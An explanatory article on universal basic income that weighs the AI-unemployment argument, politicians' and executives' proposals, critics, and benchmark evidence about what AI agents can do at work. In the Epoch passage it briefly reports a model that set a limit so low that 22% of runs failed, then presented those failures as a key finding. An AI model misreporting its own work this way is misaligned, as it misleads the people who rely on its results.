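# Universal basic income and assumptions about AI capability

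## What a basic income is and the argument for it that rests on AI

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment that a government makes to every person, regardless of income and with no requirement to work. The idea is more than two centuries old, and most arguments for it have nothing to do with computers. A newer argument is that if artificial intelligence takes over much of the work people now do for pay, a large part of the population will no longer earn wages, and the state will need another way to get income to them. Despite the interest in UBI, no country has yet made one permanent, as Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) noted in their survey of the proposals, *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*.

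### What counts as a UBI

The usual definition comes from the Basic Income Earth Network, an educational charity, whose *About basic income* lists five features. The payment is in cash, so recipients decide what to buy. It goes to individuals rather than households, at regular intervals such as every month. It is universal, meaning the rich receive it too. It is unconditional, with no means test or requirement to show willingness to work.

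BIEN leaves the amount open, and writers disagree about it. The economists Hoynes and Rothstein (2019), in *Universal Basic Income in the US and Advanced Countries*, count a payment as a UBI only if a person could live on it without earnings. Van Parijs and Vanderborght, in *Basic income*, accept less, and cite a Belgian proposal of around €600 a month, which is below the official poverty threshold. The amount matters more when the argument for a UBI rests on AI, because €600 a month would help someone with a low wage but would be a poor replacement for a lost one. Anyone who wants a UBI because wages may disappear presumably wants the larger, more expensive kind.

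Unlike a basic income, a guaranteed minimum income tops up low incomes to a set floor and shrinks as other income rises. One form is the negative income tax, under which people file a tax return and those below a threshold receive money from the tax office instead of paying it. If the top-up falls by a full euro for every euro earned, someone on the floor gains nothing from a small job. Van Parijs and Vanderborght criticize such schemes for this "poverty trap". Withdrawing the top-up more slowly reduces the problem but costs more. Confusingly, many recent American trials are called "guaranteed income", which the Stanford Basic Income Lab's *What is Basic Income?* defines as an unconditional payment to selected residents. Such a payment is not universal, and it is not necessarily a top-up.

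Unemployment insurance covers people who have lost a job. It usually pays a share of their old wage for a limited time, on condition that they look for work. This suits an economy where new jobs are available. It generally doesn't cover graduates who have never been hired.

Universal basic capital gives everyone a share in capital, such as company equity, and therefore in its returns. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank UBI, sovereign wealth funds and universal basic capital by how much control over capital they give ordinary people. Under a UBI, citizens can influence the machines that generate the income only by voting. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state holds shares on their behalf. With universal basic capital, they hold the shares themselves and keep receiving dividends even if the company moves abroad. Supporters start from how concentrated ownership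 is now. Noema's *Address ‘Affordability’ By Spreading AI Wealth Around* puts the top 10%'s share of equities at 93%.

### Ten people and two schemes

Suppose a village has ten adults and an income floor of 1,000 a month. In ordinary times, eight of them earn 3,000 each, one earns 600 from part-time work and one earns nothing. A guaranteed minimum income that falls one for one as earnings rise costs 1,400 a month: 400 for the part-timer and 1,000 for the person without work. A UBI of 1,000 for each adult costs 10,000. Now suppose that six of the eight well-paid villagers lose their jobs and find no others, and then that the remaining workers do too.

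| | Ordinary times | Seven without work | Nobody in work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total wages | 24,600 | 6,600 | 0 |
| Cost of the minimum income | 1,400 | 7,400 | 10,000 |
| Gross cost of the UBI | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The minimum income starts out cheap because most people earn too much to receive it, and its cost rises fivefold when they no longer do. The UBI's gross cost stays the same. Once nobody has any other income, the two schemes are identical. In the middle column, each costs more than all the wages still earned in the village, so even a 100% tax on wages would not cover either.

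The ordinary-times column overstates the minimum income's cost advantage, however. The philosopher Karl Widerquist explains why in *The Cost of Basic Income* (2017) with an example of two people. The government takes $1 from Havemore and gives it to Haveless. It then makes the scheme universal by taking another dollar from Havemore and giving it back to him. The gross cost has doubled, but nobody is worse off. In the village, a UBI combined with a 100% tax on everyone's first 1,000 of earnings would raise 8,600, leave 1,400 still to fund, and give each villager the same income as the minimum income does. A 50% tax on earnings, the rate Widerquist assumes, leaves a net cost of 1,700. He estimates that the net cost of a poverty-line UBI in the United States would be about a sixth of the gross cost.

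But by the same reasoning, the flat bottom row is not reassuring. When seven villagers are out of work, hardly anyone is left to hand money back, and the net cost of the UBI at the 50% rate rises from 1,700 to 7,700. Mass unemployment makes both schemes expensive in net terms.

### Reasons that need no forecast about AI

Hoynes and Rothstein distinguish several motives for a UBI, most of which do not depend on AI. One is to reduce poverty. Many low-income American families, particularly those without children, receive little or nothing from existing welfare programmes, and some people who qualify for help never claim it. Van Parijs and Vanderborght cite a French estimate that only about half of those entitled to the country's means-tested minimum income took it up. An automatic payment avoids this. But a UBI that replaced existing programmes, instead of adding to them, would spread the money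 more thinly, and Hoynes and Rothstein conclude that the lowest-income families would get much less.

Van Parijs and Vanderborght care most about freedom, and their argument depends on combining two features in BIEN's definition. Because the payment is universal, people keep it when they take a job, so they can accept work that is badly paid but interesting or useful as training. Because it carries no obligation, they can also refuse work that is badly paid and degrading. Both features are needed, because means-tested money without obligations would pay people shut out of work to keep quiet, and universal money with a work requirement would subsidise bad employers, whose staff could not afford to leave. Paying each individual also gives a woman with low earnings more say in the household, and an easier way out of it, because the money is hers.

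Others want simpler welfare. Milton Friedman advocated a negative income tax in 1962, and Econlib recounts that in its purest form it promised to do away with the intrusive and costly welfare bureaucracy. Some people hope a UBI would do the same. They usually also want more people in work, and object that benefits that shrink with earnings act as a tax on taking a job. Hoynes and Rothstein point out that the AI argument has the opposite implication. If machines are taking the jobs, a fall in the number of people looking for one is no great worry and may even be welcome. The two groups can therefore support the same policy but disagree about whether such a fall would count against it.

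The oldest argument for a basic income is common ownership. Paine's *Agrarian Justice* (1797) held that the uncultivated earth was the common property of humanity and that whoever farms a piece of it owes the community a "ground-rent". Paine proposed to pay every person, rich or poor, £15 at the age of twenty-one and £10 a year from fifty, as a right and not a charity. A levy on inherited estates would fund the payments, at roughly a tenth of each estate and more where the heirs were distant. A lump sum and a pension fall short of a UBI, but the same justification applies to any resource that can be regarded as common property.

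Hoynes and Rothstein also describe a case for a UBI based on past changes in the labour market. Between 1980 and 2014 the pre-tax income of the bottom half of Americans grew by 1%, while that of the top tenth grew by 121%. Economists disagree about how much of this to attribute to technology, trade, weaker minimum wages and employers' bargaining power. The case for a UBI as a remedy for low wages today depends little on which of them is right.

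### The argument from AI, in five premises

The AI argument for a basic income depends on assumptions about the future. Axiotes, Woodruff and Santens state theirs unusually openly in *Basic income and AI-induced unemployment*, written for the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank in London. They assume that AI is superhuman at every human task and that no new jobs with a liveable income replace the old ones. Popular versions of the argument leave more of their assumptions unstated. Andrew Yang's 2020 presidential campaign, described in Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021), went more or less directly from a forecast of jobs lost to technology to a proposal of $1,000 a month for every adult. The full argument has five premises.

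1. Capability: AI will be able to do much paid work more cheaply than people.
2. Deployment: employers will use it at scale, and soon.
3. Displacement: demand for human work will fall, and the fall will last.
4. Funding: the gains will be large, and the state will be able to collect enough of them.
5. Instrument: universal cash is a better use of that money than targeted help.

Capability is the only one of the five that is purely about AI. It concerns what systems can do at a stated quality, reliability and cost, whether or not anyone uses them for it. Researchers often measure something close to it called exposure, which is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up. In March 2023, OpenAI researchers estimated that about 19% of American workers might see at least half of their tasks affected. This is not an estimate of job losses, since a lawyer who drafts contracts in half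 the time may lose work or may take on twice as many clients. If the capability assumption is false, the whole AI argument for a basic income fails, including the hope that AI will fund it, but the arguments from poverty, freedom, simplicity and common ownership are unaffected.

Deployment depends partly on the AI itself, since unreliable systems are hard to put to use, but at least as much on managers, regulators and the cost of reorganising a firm. Growiec and colleagues judge that AI's economic effects outside narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing have so far been disappointing, probably because of delays in deployment. Slow deployment would postpone the case for a UBI rather than refute it, so there would still be reason to prepare. Workers would have time to retrain or retire, and help for the particular trades under pressure might be enough in the meantime.

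Displacement means work passing from people to machines, not counting any new work that appears. The third premise is stronger, because it requires displacement to outpace new work permanently. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) attributes the difference between mass unemployment and a manageable rate to this balance, not to the technology. Much depends on whether AI and human labour are complements, so that more of one raises the value of the other, or substitutes, so that one can replace the other. Growiec and colleagues trace the labour share, the part of national income paid for work, through three cases. If AI remains a tool that people use, the labour share holds up in the long run. If AI fully automates some essential tasks but not others, people move to the remaining tasks, where they are scarce and well paid, and the labour share again holds up after a transition that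 may be long and unequal. The labour share heads towards zero only if AI can do all essential economic tasks without people, which is what "transformative AI" means here.

The premises are not independent, because the more extreme the assumption about AI capability, the less is left for economics to decide. Growiec and colleagues think some form of UBI may become necessary if automation is full or nearly full. Even then, a low labour share need not mean high unemployment, since some people may keep working for very little pay.

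If AI is capable and widely deployed but does not displace workers, people keep their jobs and the country becomes much richer. A UBI would then not be needed to support people who had lost their work, but it could still be a dividend like the one Paine proposed, with AI in place of land. Scott Santens argues for such a dividend on the grounds that the public supplied the data on which companies trained their models. His argument rests on ownership, so it would apply even at full employment.

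Funding a basic income from AI depends on both economics and politics. AI rents are the income from AI that goes to the owners of the systems and hardware, and public capture is the share of those rents that the state collects. Governments now rely heavily on taxing wages, and Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, show that the most a labour tax can raise, as a share of output, approaches zero as the share of income going to capital approaches one. Revenue therefore falls just as need grows, as it did in the village. Even large AI rents may not help a country if they arise abroad. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* gives the example of Britain, which can afford a safety net for displaced analysts only if the Treasury can tax what American AI companies earn there. A country could therefore see the first three premises come true and the fourth fail. It would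 need a basic income but be unable to fund it, and would be pushed towards smaller payments or a guaranteed minimum income, which by then would save much less relative to a basic income than it does now.

The instrument premise is about policy, and one can reject it while accepting all the earlier premises. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025), which calculates how capable AI must be to fund a UBI-sized transfer, notes that the same revenue could pay for wage supplements or public services. The best argument for universal cash is that nobody knows what form the disruption will take, as Axiotes and colleagues observe. Unemployment insurance suits a world of lost jobs and in-work benefits suit a world of low wages, while universal cash covers both. Kearney and Mogstad (2019), in *Universal Basic Income (UBI) as a Policy Response to Current Challenges*, object that a UBI would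 cost a great deal and do very little to reduce inequality, and they prefer wage subsidies and targeted cash. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) raises a narrower objection. In its model, firms automate more than is good for the economy as a whole, and a UBI, which goes to employed and displaced people alike, cushions the effects without changing any firm's incentive to automate.

Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, goes furthest in separating the last premise from the rest. He takes seriously the possibility of an economy in which most people have no job, and expects that the state could raise the revenue to respond. But he would spend that revenue on large subsidies for many kinds of work, including work that is unpaid today, because he doubts that a permanent UBI would keep a society healthy through such a change.

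## What supporters and critics assume about AI

People who propose a basic income as a response to AI rarely explain what they expect AI to do, by when, how large the payment would be and who would fund it. The two best-known proposals that cover all of this, which are also the oldest, are Andrew Yang's from his campaign for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination and a 2021 plan by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Later supporters have mostly assumed more powerful AI and given fewer figures.

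### Yang and Altman

Yang's campaign forecast that new technology would put one in three American workers at risk of losing their jobs within twelve years, and that new jobs would not appear fast enough to replace those lost. He talked mostly about truck drivers, cashiers and call-centre staff, so his forecast assumed only modest advances in AI. He offered every adult $1,000 a month and planned to pay for much of it with a 10% value-added tax. This tax applies to sales whether people or machines made the goods, so it would raise money even if AI made nobody rich. Consumers would bear much of the tax, but even if shops passed on all of it, someone would have to spend $120,000 a year on taxed goods before it cancelled out the payment.

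In *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman (2021) predicted that programs would read legal documents and give medical advice within five years, do assembly-line work within ten, and do almost everything, including scientific research, in the decades after that. The first prediction came true on time. Altman expected power to shift from labour to capital, so he proposed taxing capital. Each year, large companies would give 2.5% of their market value, in shares, to an "American Equity Fund", landowners would pay 2.5% of the value of their land, and every adult would receive a distribution from the fund. The full rate would apply only once the economy had grown by 50%. He noted that growth of this size had taken thirteen years up to 2019, but he expected AI to make it much quicker.

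Liu, in *Beyond Redistribution*, puts the projected payment at $13,500 a year after ten years and calls it hardly enough to free people from the need to work. Altman expected the money to go further than it does today, because labour is a large part of the cost of most things and AI would make it cheap. One of his examples is a house that robots build from local materials on land the owner already has, but people without land would still face the expense of buying it. Nicholson, in *Sorry Elon, universal basic income won't solve the AI jobs apocalypse*, argues that the supply of housing, healthcare and energy cannot grow as fast as that of software, because of scarce land, planning rules and professional licensing. People would spend their extra cash on these things and push up their prices. Whether $13,500 is a decent income therefore depends on how well robots can build homes and care for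 patients, and on how much governments allow them to do so.

Altman has since gradually changed his mind about cash. In July 2025 he was still fairly excited about giving everybody money, according to Quartz's *AI is coming for our jobs*. He also came to prefer what he called "Universal Basic Wealth", an ownership share of what AI produces, because he thinks people want agency and a stake in the future, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman's Most Honest AI Interview Ever Is Wild*. In April 2026 he told The Atlantic's chief executive that he no longer believed in UBI as much as he once had, according to *Sam Altman on Where AI Models Go Next* (2026), an interview published by The Most Interesting Thing in AI. Weeks, in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*, quotes him as wanting "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else". He still thinks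 cash can be useful, and he put $14 million of his own money into a trial of monthly payments, according to Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years*.

The 2021 plan already gave people shares, so this is less of a reversal than it sounds. But a fixed payment stays the same whatever AI companies earn, while a stake pays out only if they make large profits. A stake therefore helps displaced workers only if profits rise as jobs disappear. If competition made AI very cheap, workers could lose their jobs to it while their shares paid them little.

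How much citizens would receive also depends on the size of the public's stake. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that could pay citizens directly. According to Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (2026), donated shares would seed the fund, and some in the industry guess at a stake of between 1% and 5%. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would require companies to give up 50%. The tax Altman proposed in 2021 would have collected about 5% of each large company after two years at the full rate, and about 22% after ten. A 5% stake in Anthropic, which was worth $965 billion in June 2026, is roughly $180 per American adult, and the yearly dividends would be a small fraction of that.

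### Musk and Amodei

Elon Musk makes the largest promise. Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, quotes his forecast that work will be optional in less than 20 years, and perhaps in as little as 10 or 15. Musk then expects a "universal high income" with the best medical care, food, housing and transport for everyone. Rogelberg (2026), in *Musk's fantasy for a future where work is optional*, points out that he has said little else about how it would work. Musk has also predicted that money will be irrelevant, which would make an income pointless. The two predictions are compatible if the income is a temporary step toward a world of free goods, or just a way of describing one. He doesn't say how large the income would be or who would pay for it.

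Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has a shorter timetable but is more cautious about the economics. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he wrote that if current trends in computing power and capability hold for another year or two, the likely result is "powerful AI", which he compares to a country of geniuses in a datacentre. He does not conclude from this that people will need a basic income. He thinks lasting job loss is a "decent possibility", and wants governments to try other measures first, such as better statistics on displacement, tax incentives for firms that avoid layoffs, and wage insurance, which compensates people who have to take a lower-paid job. He would turn to long-term income support only if displacement is large and permanently reduces the demand for labour. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself*, reports that the policy framework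 Anthropic published alongside the essay also keeps basic income for the worst of three levels of unemployment.

Amodei would fund the support by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax, but he names no amount. He writes of supporting a significant fraction of the labour force, not everyone, so a generous guaranteed minimum income would fit his description as well as a UBI would. He also mentions universal capital accounts as another option. Headlines that list him as a UBI supporter are accurate only if they include his condition.

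### Ministers in Britain and Germany

Jason Stockwood, Britain's investment minister and a longtime technology investor, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the country would have to "soft-land those industries that go away". He suggested some sort of UBI, along with lifelong learning so that people can retrain. According to Rogelberg, he had earlier floated taxing technology companies to pay for it. Retraining only makes sense if there will be other jobs to train for, so Stockwood seems to assume that some industries will shrink while others hire. This assumption is much weaker than Musk's, and it makes it harder to see why everyone should get the payment.

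Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, made a bleaker forecast. He wrote that AI would noticeably change the labour market "this year", with programs generating most code, agents taking over customer service and algorithms handling routine legal work, according to osna.fm's *German Digital Minister Warns AI Will Rapidly Reshape Germany's Job Market*. osna.fm's *Germany's Digital Minister Warns of AI-Driven Job Losses* reports that in March 2026 he called a basic income part of the solution. He expected growth from AI to bring in the necessary tax revenue, and warned that people also need purposeful activity.

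By October Wildberger had dropped the phrase "unconditional basic income", which he thought had too much baggage, but he still wanted to look closely at the concept. He told the Tagesspiegel that AI would create more employment in the long run, though in different jobs, according to a summary by the news agency dts (2026), *Wildberger will Grundeinkommens-Konzept weiter prüfen*. He wanted to tax the very high revenue from AI, but he talked of spending the money on retraining and rebuilding the labour market, and did not promise it for a basic income. Experts interviewed by Kipper (2026) in *Experten zerlegen Vorstoß zur KI-Steuer* opposed even the tax, which they thought would miss the real cause of the welfare state's money problems, threaten mid-sized firms and damage Germany's competitiveness.

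Chancellor Friedrich Merz has said less about basic income than some reports suggest. When a journalist asked him at the government's digital summit in November whether AI would make one necessary, he said he saw many disadvantages in it, but that AI would change work so fundamentally that Germany would have to think about such questions in the coming years. He did not propose a basic income, but Walsroder Zeitung's *KI frisst Arbeitsplätze* (2026) took his answer as a hint of sympathy, because his party's line would have been a plain no. By December, Wildberger was forecasting strong growth and new jobs, on certain conditions, according to dpa-AFX's *Wildberger erwartet kräftigen Wachstumsschub durch KI* (2026).

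| | What AI will do | When | Payment | Source of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, 2020 | Put a third of workers' jobs at risk | Within 12 years | $1,000 a month | Mostly a 10% value-added tax |
| Altman, 2021 | Legal and medical advice, then factory work, then almost everything | 5 years, 10 years, later decades | $13,500 a year after ten years | Yearly 2.5% tax on large companies and land |
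| Altman, 2026 | Upset the balance between labour and capital | No date | A stake of unstated size | Donated shares, in OpenAI's proposal |
| Musk | Make all work optional | 10 to 20 years | "High", no figure | Not stated |
| Amodei, 2026 | Most cognitive tasks, far better than people | 1 to 2 years | No figure | Taxes on AI companies or capital gains |
| Stockwood, 2026 | Make some industries disappear | No date | No figure | Tax on technology companies |
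| Wildberger, 2026 | Coding, customer service, routine legal work | Already beginning | No figure | Growth and a tax on AI revenue |
| Merz, 2026 | Change work fundamentally | Coming years | No proposal | Growth |

The dates in the table are for AI capability or its first effects on jobs. Nobody gives a date for the tax revenue, which could easily come later. The futurist Martin Ford, who has argued for a basic income for more than 15 years, thinks AI needs less ability to replace office workers than to raise economic growth, as Quartz reports. Unemployment could then rise before growth does and cause a recession that slows AI progress. If Ford is right, Altman's 2021 plan has a serious flaw, because the tax reaches its full rate only after the economy has grown by half. The German position that growth must come first has the same problem. Yang's tax would start immediately, but it would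 raise less if unemployed people cut their spending.

### What the critics dispute

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are prominent critics of forecasts like Musk's and Amodei's. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the economy over decades as firms reorganised around them. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, useful products and wide adoption, and they think different things limit how fast each can happen. High test scores often overstate how reliable a system is at real work. They expect that as AI spreads, more and more jobs will consist of telling it what to do and checking the results.

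Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about deployment at least as much as capability, so new models are less likely to undermine it than a claim that AI cannot do some task. Amodei notes that in four years models went from barely writing coherent code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. That is strong evidence about capability and some evidence about deployment, but AI companies are probably the easiest places to deploy AI, and hospitals and tax offices may take much longer. Someone could accept all of Amodei's predictions about models over the next two years and still agree with them about employment over the next ten.

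Other critics doubt that displacement will last. The economist David Autor argues that AI could let more workers make decisions now reserved for experts, and calls talk of mass joblessness defeatist. Google's president, Ruth Porat, cites his finding that 60% of today's jobs did not exist 80 years ago. Ford replies that earlier technologies did not replace people's core competence, their ability to think, and Amodei argues much the same. The 60% figure doesn't show whether AI will follow the same pattern, because it comes entirely from a period when machines could not do most mental work.

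German officials are closer to Autor's view. *AI, the Future of Work* (Mureithi, 2026) reports that Andrea Nahles, head of the Federal Employment Agency, expects AI to eliminate about 800,000 jobs over 15 years and create a similar number. *How is the German gov't planning to regulate AI at work* (Logan) reports that the labour minister, Bärbel Bas, thinks restructuring is more likely than job losses and wants to train nearly two-thirds of working-age adults in AI tools. By October, Wildberger also expected more employment in the long run, so his disagreement with Nahles and Bas is about how rough the transition will be and whether cash should be part of the response.

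The economist Daron Acemoglu argued against UBI in 2019. According to Quartz's summary, he thinks a government should not pay money to the same people it taxes. He argues that replacing all other welfare with a UBI would be a "terrible idea", since it could take care away from seriously ill people and give money to billionaires. He also compares UBI to the "bread and circuses" of the Roman Empire, because it keeps people quiet without giving them economic opportunity or political agency.

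The first two objections concern UBI itself and would apply even if no job were ever automated. Widerquist's distinction between gross and net cost is a partial reply to the first. The second applies only to versions of UBI that abolish other support. The third depends on a view about AI, because governments can offer people economic opportunity instead of cash only if there are worthwhile jobs for them to do. Under full automation there might not be, and Acemoglu's alternative would then be unavailable.

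Liu's objection is about power and doesn't depend on how many jobs AI will take. She agrees that a UBI could help displaced workers and reduce inequality, but she says the debate treats automation as something that simply happens, when managers choose it. She argues that shops installed self-checkouts to cut labour costs by shifting work to customers, not because the machines were better. If the state promises to compensate people who lose out, firms may feel free to automate more aggressively. She would rather strengthen unions, spread employee ownership, and direct innovation towards tools that make workers more productive.

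In the model in *The AI Layoff Trap*, a UBI leaves each firm's incentive to automate unchanged, which counts against the simplest form of Liu's fear. She could answer that the payment also weakens public resistance, which the result doesn't account for. The economist Ioana Marinescu, whom Rogelberg interviewed, suggests that the tax matters too, because taxing companies that benefit from AI would slow its adoption and give workers time to find other jobs. A harder problem for Liu is that unions have bargaining power because employers need workers, and they would lose most of it if AI could do the work more cheaply. Unlike ownership, stronger unions are therefore most useful if AI capability stays limited or if workers win lasting rights early.

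That helps explain why some socialists and some AI executives now both want the public to own part of AI, though they disagree about how much and about who should be in control. Weeks warns that private schemes could replace democratic citizenship with dependence on companies, and wants public legislation and progressive taxes. Nicholson similarly warns about relying on technology executives for a replacement welfare state.

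Nicholson's main argument is about cost. Paying every British adult around £400 a month would cost over £200 billion a year, comparable to the entire budget of the National Health Service, which is a serious objection to introducing a UBI now. Her figure doesn't refute Musk, because he is describing an economy with more robots than people, where £200 billion might be a small sum. But his forecast doesn't help a minister who has to write next year's budget. Kirsten Herrmann of the German group Mein Grundeinkommen, whom Mureithi quotes, wants a basic income in place before any labour market crisis, so she does have to answer Nicholson's objection about cost.

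### The charge that talk of a UBI is hype

When the head of an AI company says society will need a basic income because his products will take so many jobs, he is also telling investors how valuable those products are. The timing invites suspicion. In the week Amodei's essay appeared, Huamani noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had both recently announced moves towards selling shares to the public, following Musk's SpaceX. Liu makes a subtler version of the charge, that UBI proposals serve a "deceptive function" because they make displacement look inevitable and leave the public to argue only about compensation. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, reports a related complaint from critics who called OpenAI's April proposals a cover for "regulatory nihilism".

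Amodei replies that many people in his industry want the opposite. They think AI has a public relations problem and needs "better marketing", but he thinks people are worried about real risks. He writes that he warns about job losses to give governments and firms time to respond, and that lasting displacement should be prevented. He also calls for taxes that Anthropic would presumably have to pay and for a government power to block unsafe models, which seem unlikely requests if his aim were to advertise. A sceptic could answer that a proposed tax costs a company nothing until a legislature passes it. Still, AI companies do not all promote the same message about basic income. Altman, Microsoft and Anthropic have funded an initiative called RAISE US, whose chief executive, Gina Raimondo, likened UBI to "the end of America", according to Nicholson.

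Commercial interest is a good reason not to accept an executive's forecast on trust, but it does not show that the forecast is wrong. Ford was predicting mass displacement before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Nahles, who does not sell AI, expects roughly as many new jobs as lost ones. Critics often claim both that AI is overhyped and that it will give its owners more power. These claims are hard to reconcile, because if AI cannot do the work, its owners will not gain much power by replacing workers with it. Liu avoids the contradiction by arguing that firms can use even mediocre automation to cut costs and control staff.

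Self-interest probably distorts what people say about funding more than it distorts their forecasts of AI capability. A company that expects to be very rich has reason to prefer donating a few per cent of its shares to losing half of them by law. Promises made today may also not last. Marinescu worries that the people who gain from AI will later ask why they should pay for everyone else's problems. She adds that nobody yet knows who the winners will be, which may make a tax easier to agree on now than later.

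## What AI systems can do today and what that says about jobs

The capability premise is that AI will be able to do much paid work more cheaply than people. An employer who wants to replace someone completely needs AI that can do each task, do it reliably enough that nobody has to check, cost less than the person (including any checking), and handle the whole job from end to end, with its phone calls, changed instructions and awkward customers. An impressive demonstration shows only that AI can do a task once.

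People can still lose their jobs to AI that does only part of their work. If AI takes over a third of a twelve-person team's work and the amount of work stays the same, eight people can do the rest. But the amount of work may well grow once it becomes cheaper, and no test of an AI model can measure that.

### How long a task AI can finish

The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR pays professionals to do self-contained tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. METR then gives each model six attempts at every task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time people needed. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about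 half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, though it usually finishes much faster than a person.

The horizon has grown faster than even people who follow it closely expected. In January 2026 the longest measured was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster now at METR, predicted about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March METR had estimated about 12 hours for the next version, Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already felt much too conservative.

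Nobody knows exactly how long the horizon is now. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR has few very long tasks and often has to guess how long people would need for them. In May it warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. In June METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated problem runs.

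Independent checks suggest that METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons more than twice as long or less than half as long. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

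METR says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs. It compares AI with a newcomer who knows nothing about the project, whereas an experienced employee would know a great deal. The tasks have clear instructions, and a computer can score the results. AI performance dropped substantially when METR's researchers judged the work as a whole instead. METR (2026) also notes that none of the tasks involved interaction with a person, which is a large part of most jobs.

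In November METR published harder tests in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were still improving exponentially on some abilities but were weaker at work that called for judgment. For example, METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. One likely reason is that developers train models largely by trial and error, which works best when a computer can check the answer. A computer can easily check whether code runs, but not whether a manager chose the right project.

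### What happens in real offices

OpenAI has measured how its agents do on tasks its own researchers give them, which is closer to ordinary work. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Some of the gain may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate.

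Success rates vary widely between tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the time on complex code for running finished models. Both are technical tasks at the same company, so workers can learn little about their own jobs from an average success rate. People also still help with many of the successful tasks. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that, over an earlier six-month period, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

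In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam thinks that OpenAI's data discredit forecasts based on METR's chart. He looks at the length of tasks on which agents succeed 80% of the time, which is closer to what an employer would want. He calculates that the task lengths extrapolated from the chart are 33 times as long as those OpenAI sees internally and 41 times as long as those Google sees. His figures imply that OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about 12 minutes.

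The exact ratio is doubtful because Naam compares OpenAI's figures with an extrapolation rather than METR's own measurements, and some of the tasks researchers hand over may be impossible for anyone. But the gap is so large that it would probably remain after a generous correction, and METR's own warnings about tidy tasks give reason to expect it. However, OpenAI's success rate on real two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, so messy work has not stopped progress altogether.

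Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried to automate its own staff's work. It gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*) graded the results as they would grade a colleague's. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised all of their work. In one pilot experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

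Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, so Epoch now partly automates that work and has dropped it from the test. Because the test contains only tasks that AI has not yet mastered, a low score is partly a result of its design. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested newer models and found that none met the standard for employees.

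The ORGWorld test comes closest to measuring whether AI can do a whole job. It puts models through simulated nine-hour workdays in which their responsibilities change and they have to follow the organisation's rules without constant direction. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). That is a remarkable result for software, though an employee who failed three days in ten would not keep the job for long. Only a few expensive models currently come close to that score, and 13 of the 18 tested completed fewer than 20% of the days.

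Results on freelance work looked much worse a year earlier. In October 2025 the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 design, video, architecture and other projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. The best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of them. All the agents tested are several generations old, so the 2.5% is a useful baseline but doesn't describe AI today.

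### When AI is cheaper than a person

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the price of a given level of AI performance falls about 13-fold a year. Answering a PhD-level science question with 75% accuracy cost about 30 cents in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes this decline as faster than for any other transformative technology in history. Earlier estimates varied widely with the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate of 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and about threefold on another.

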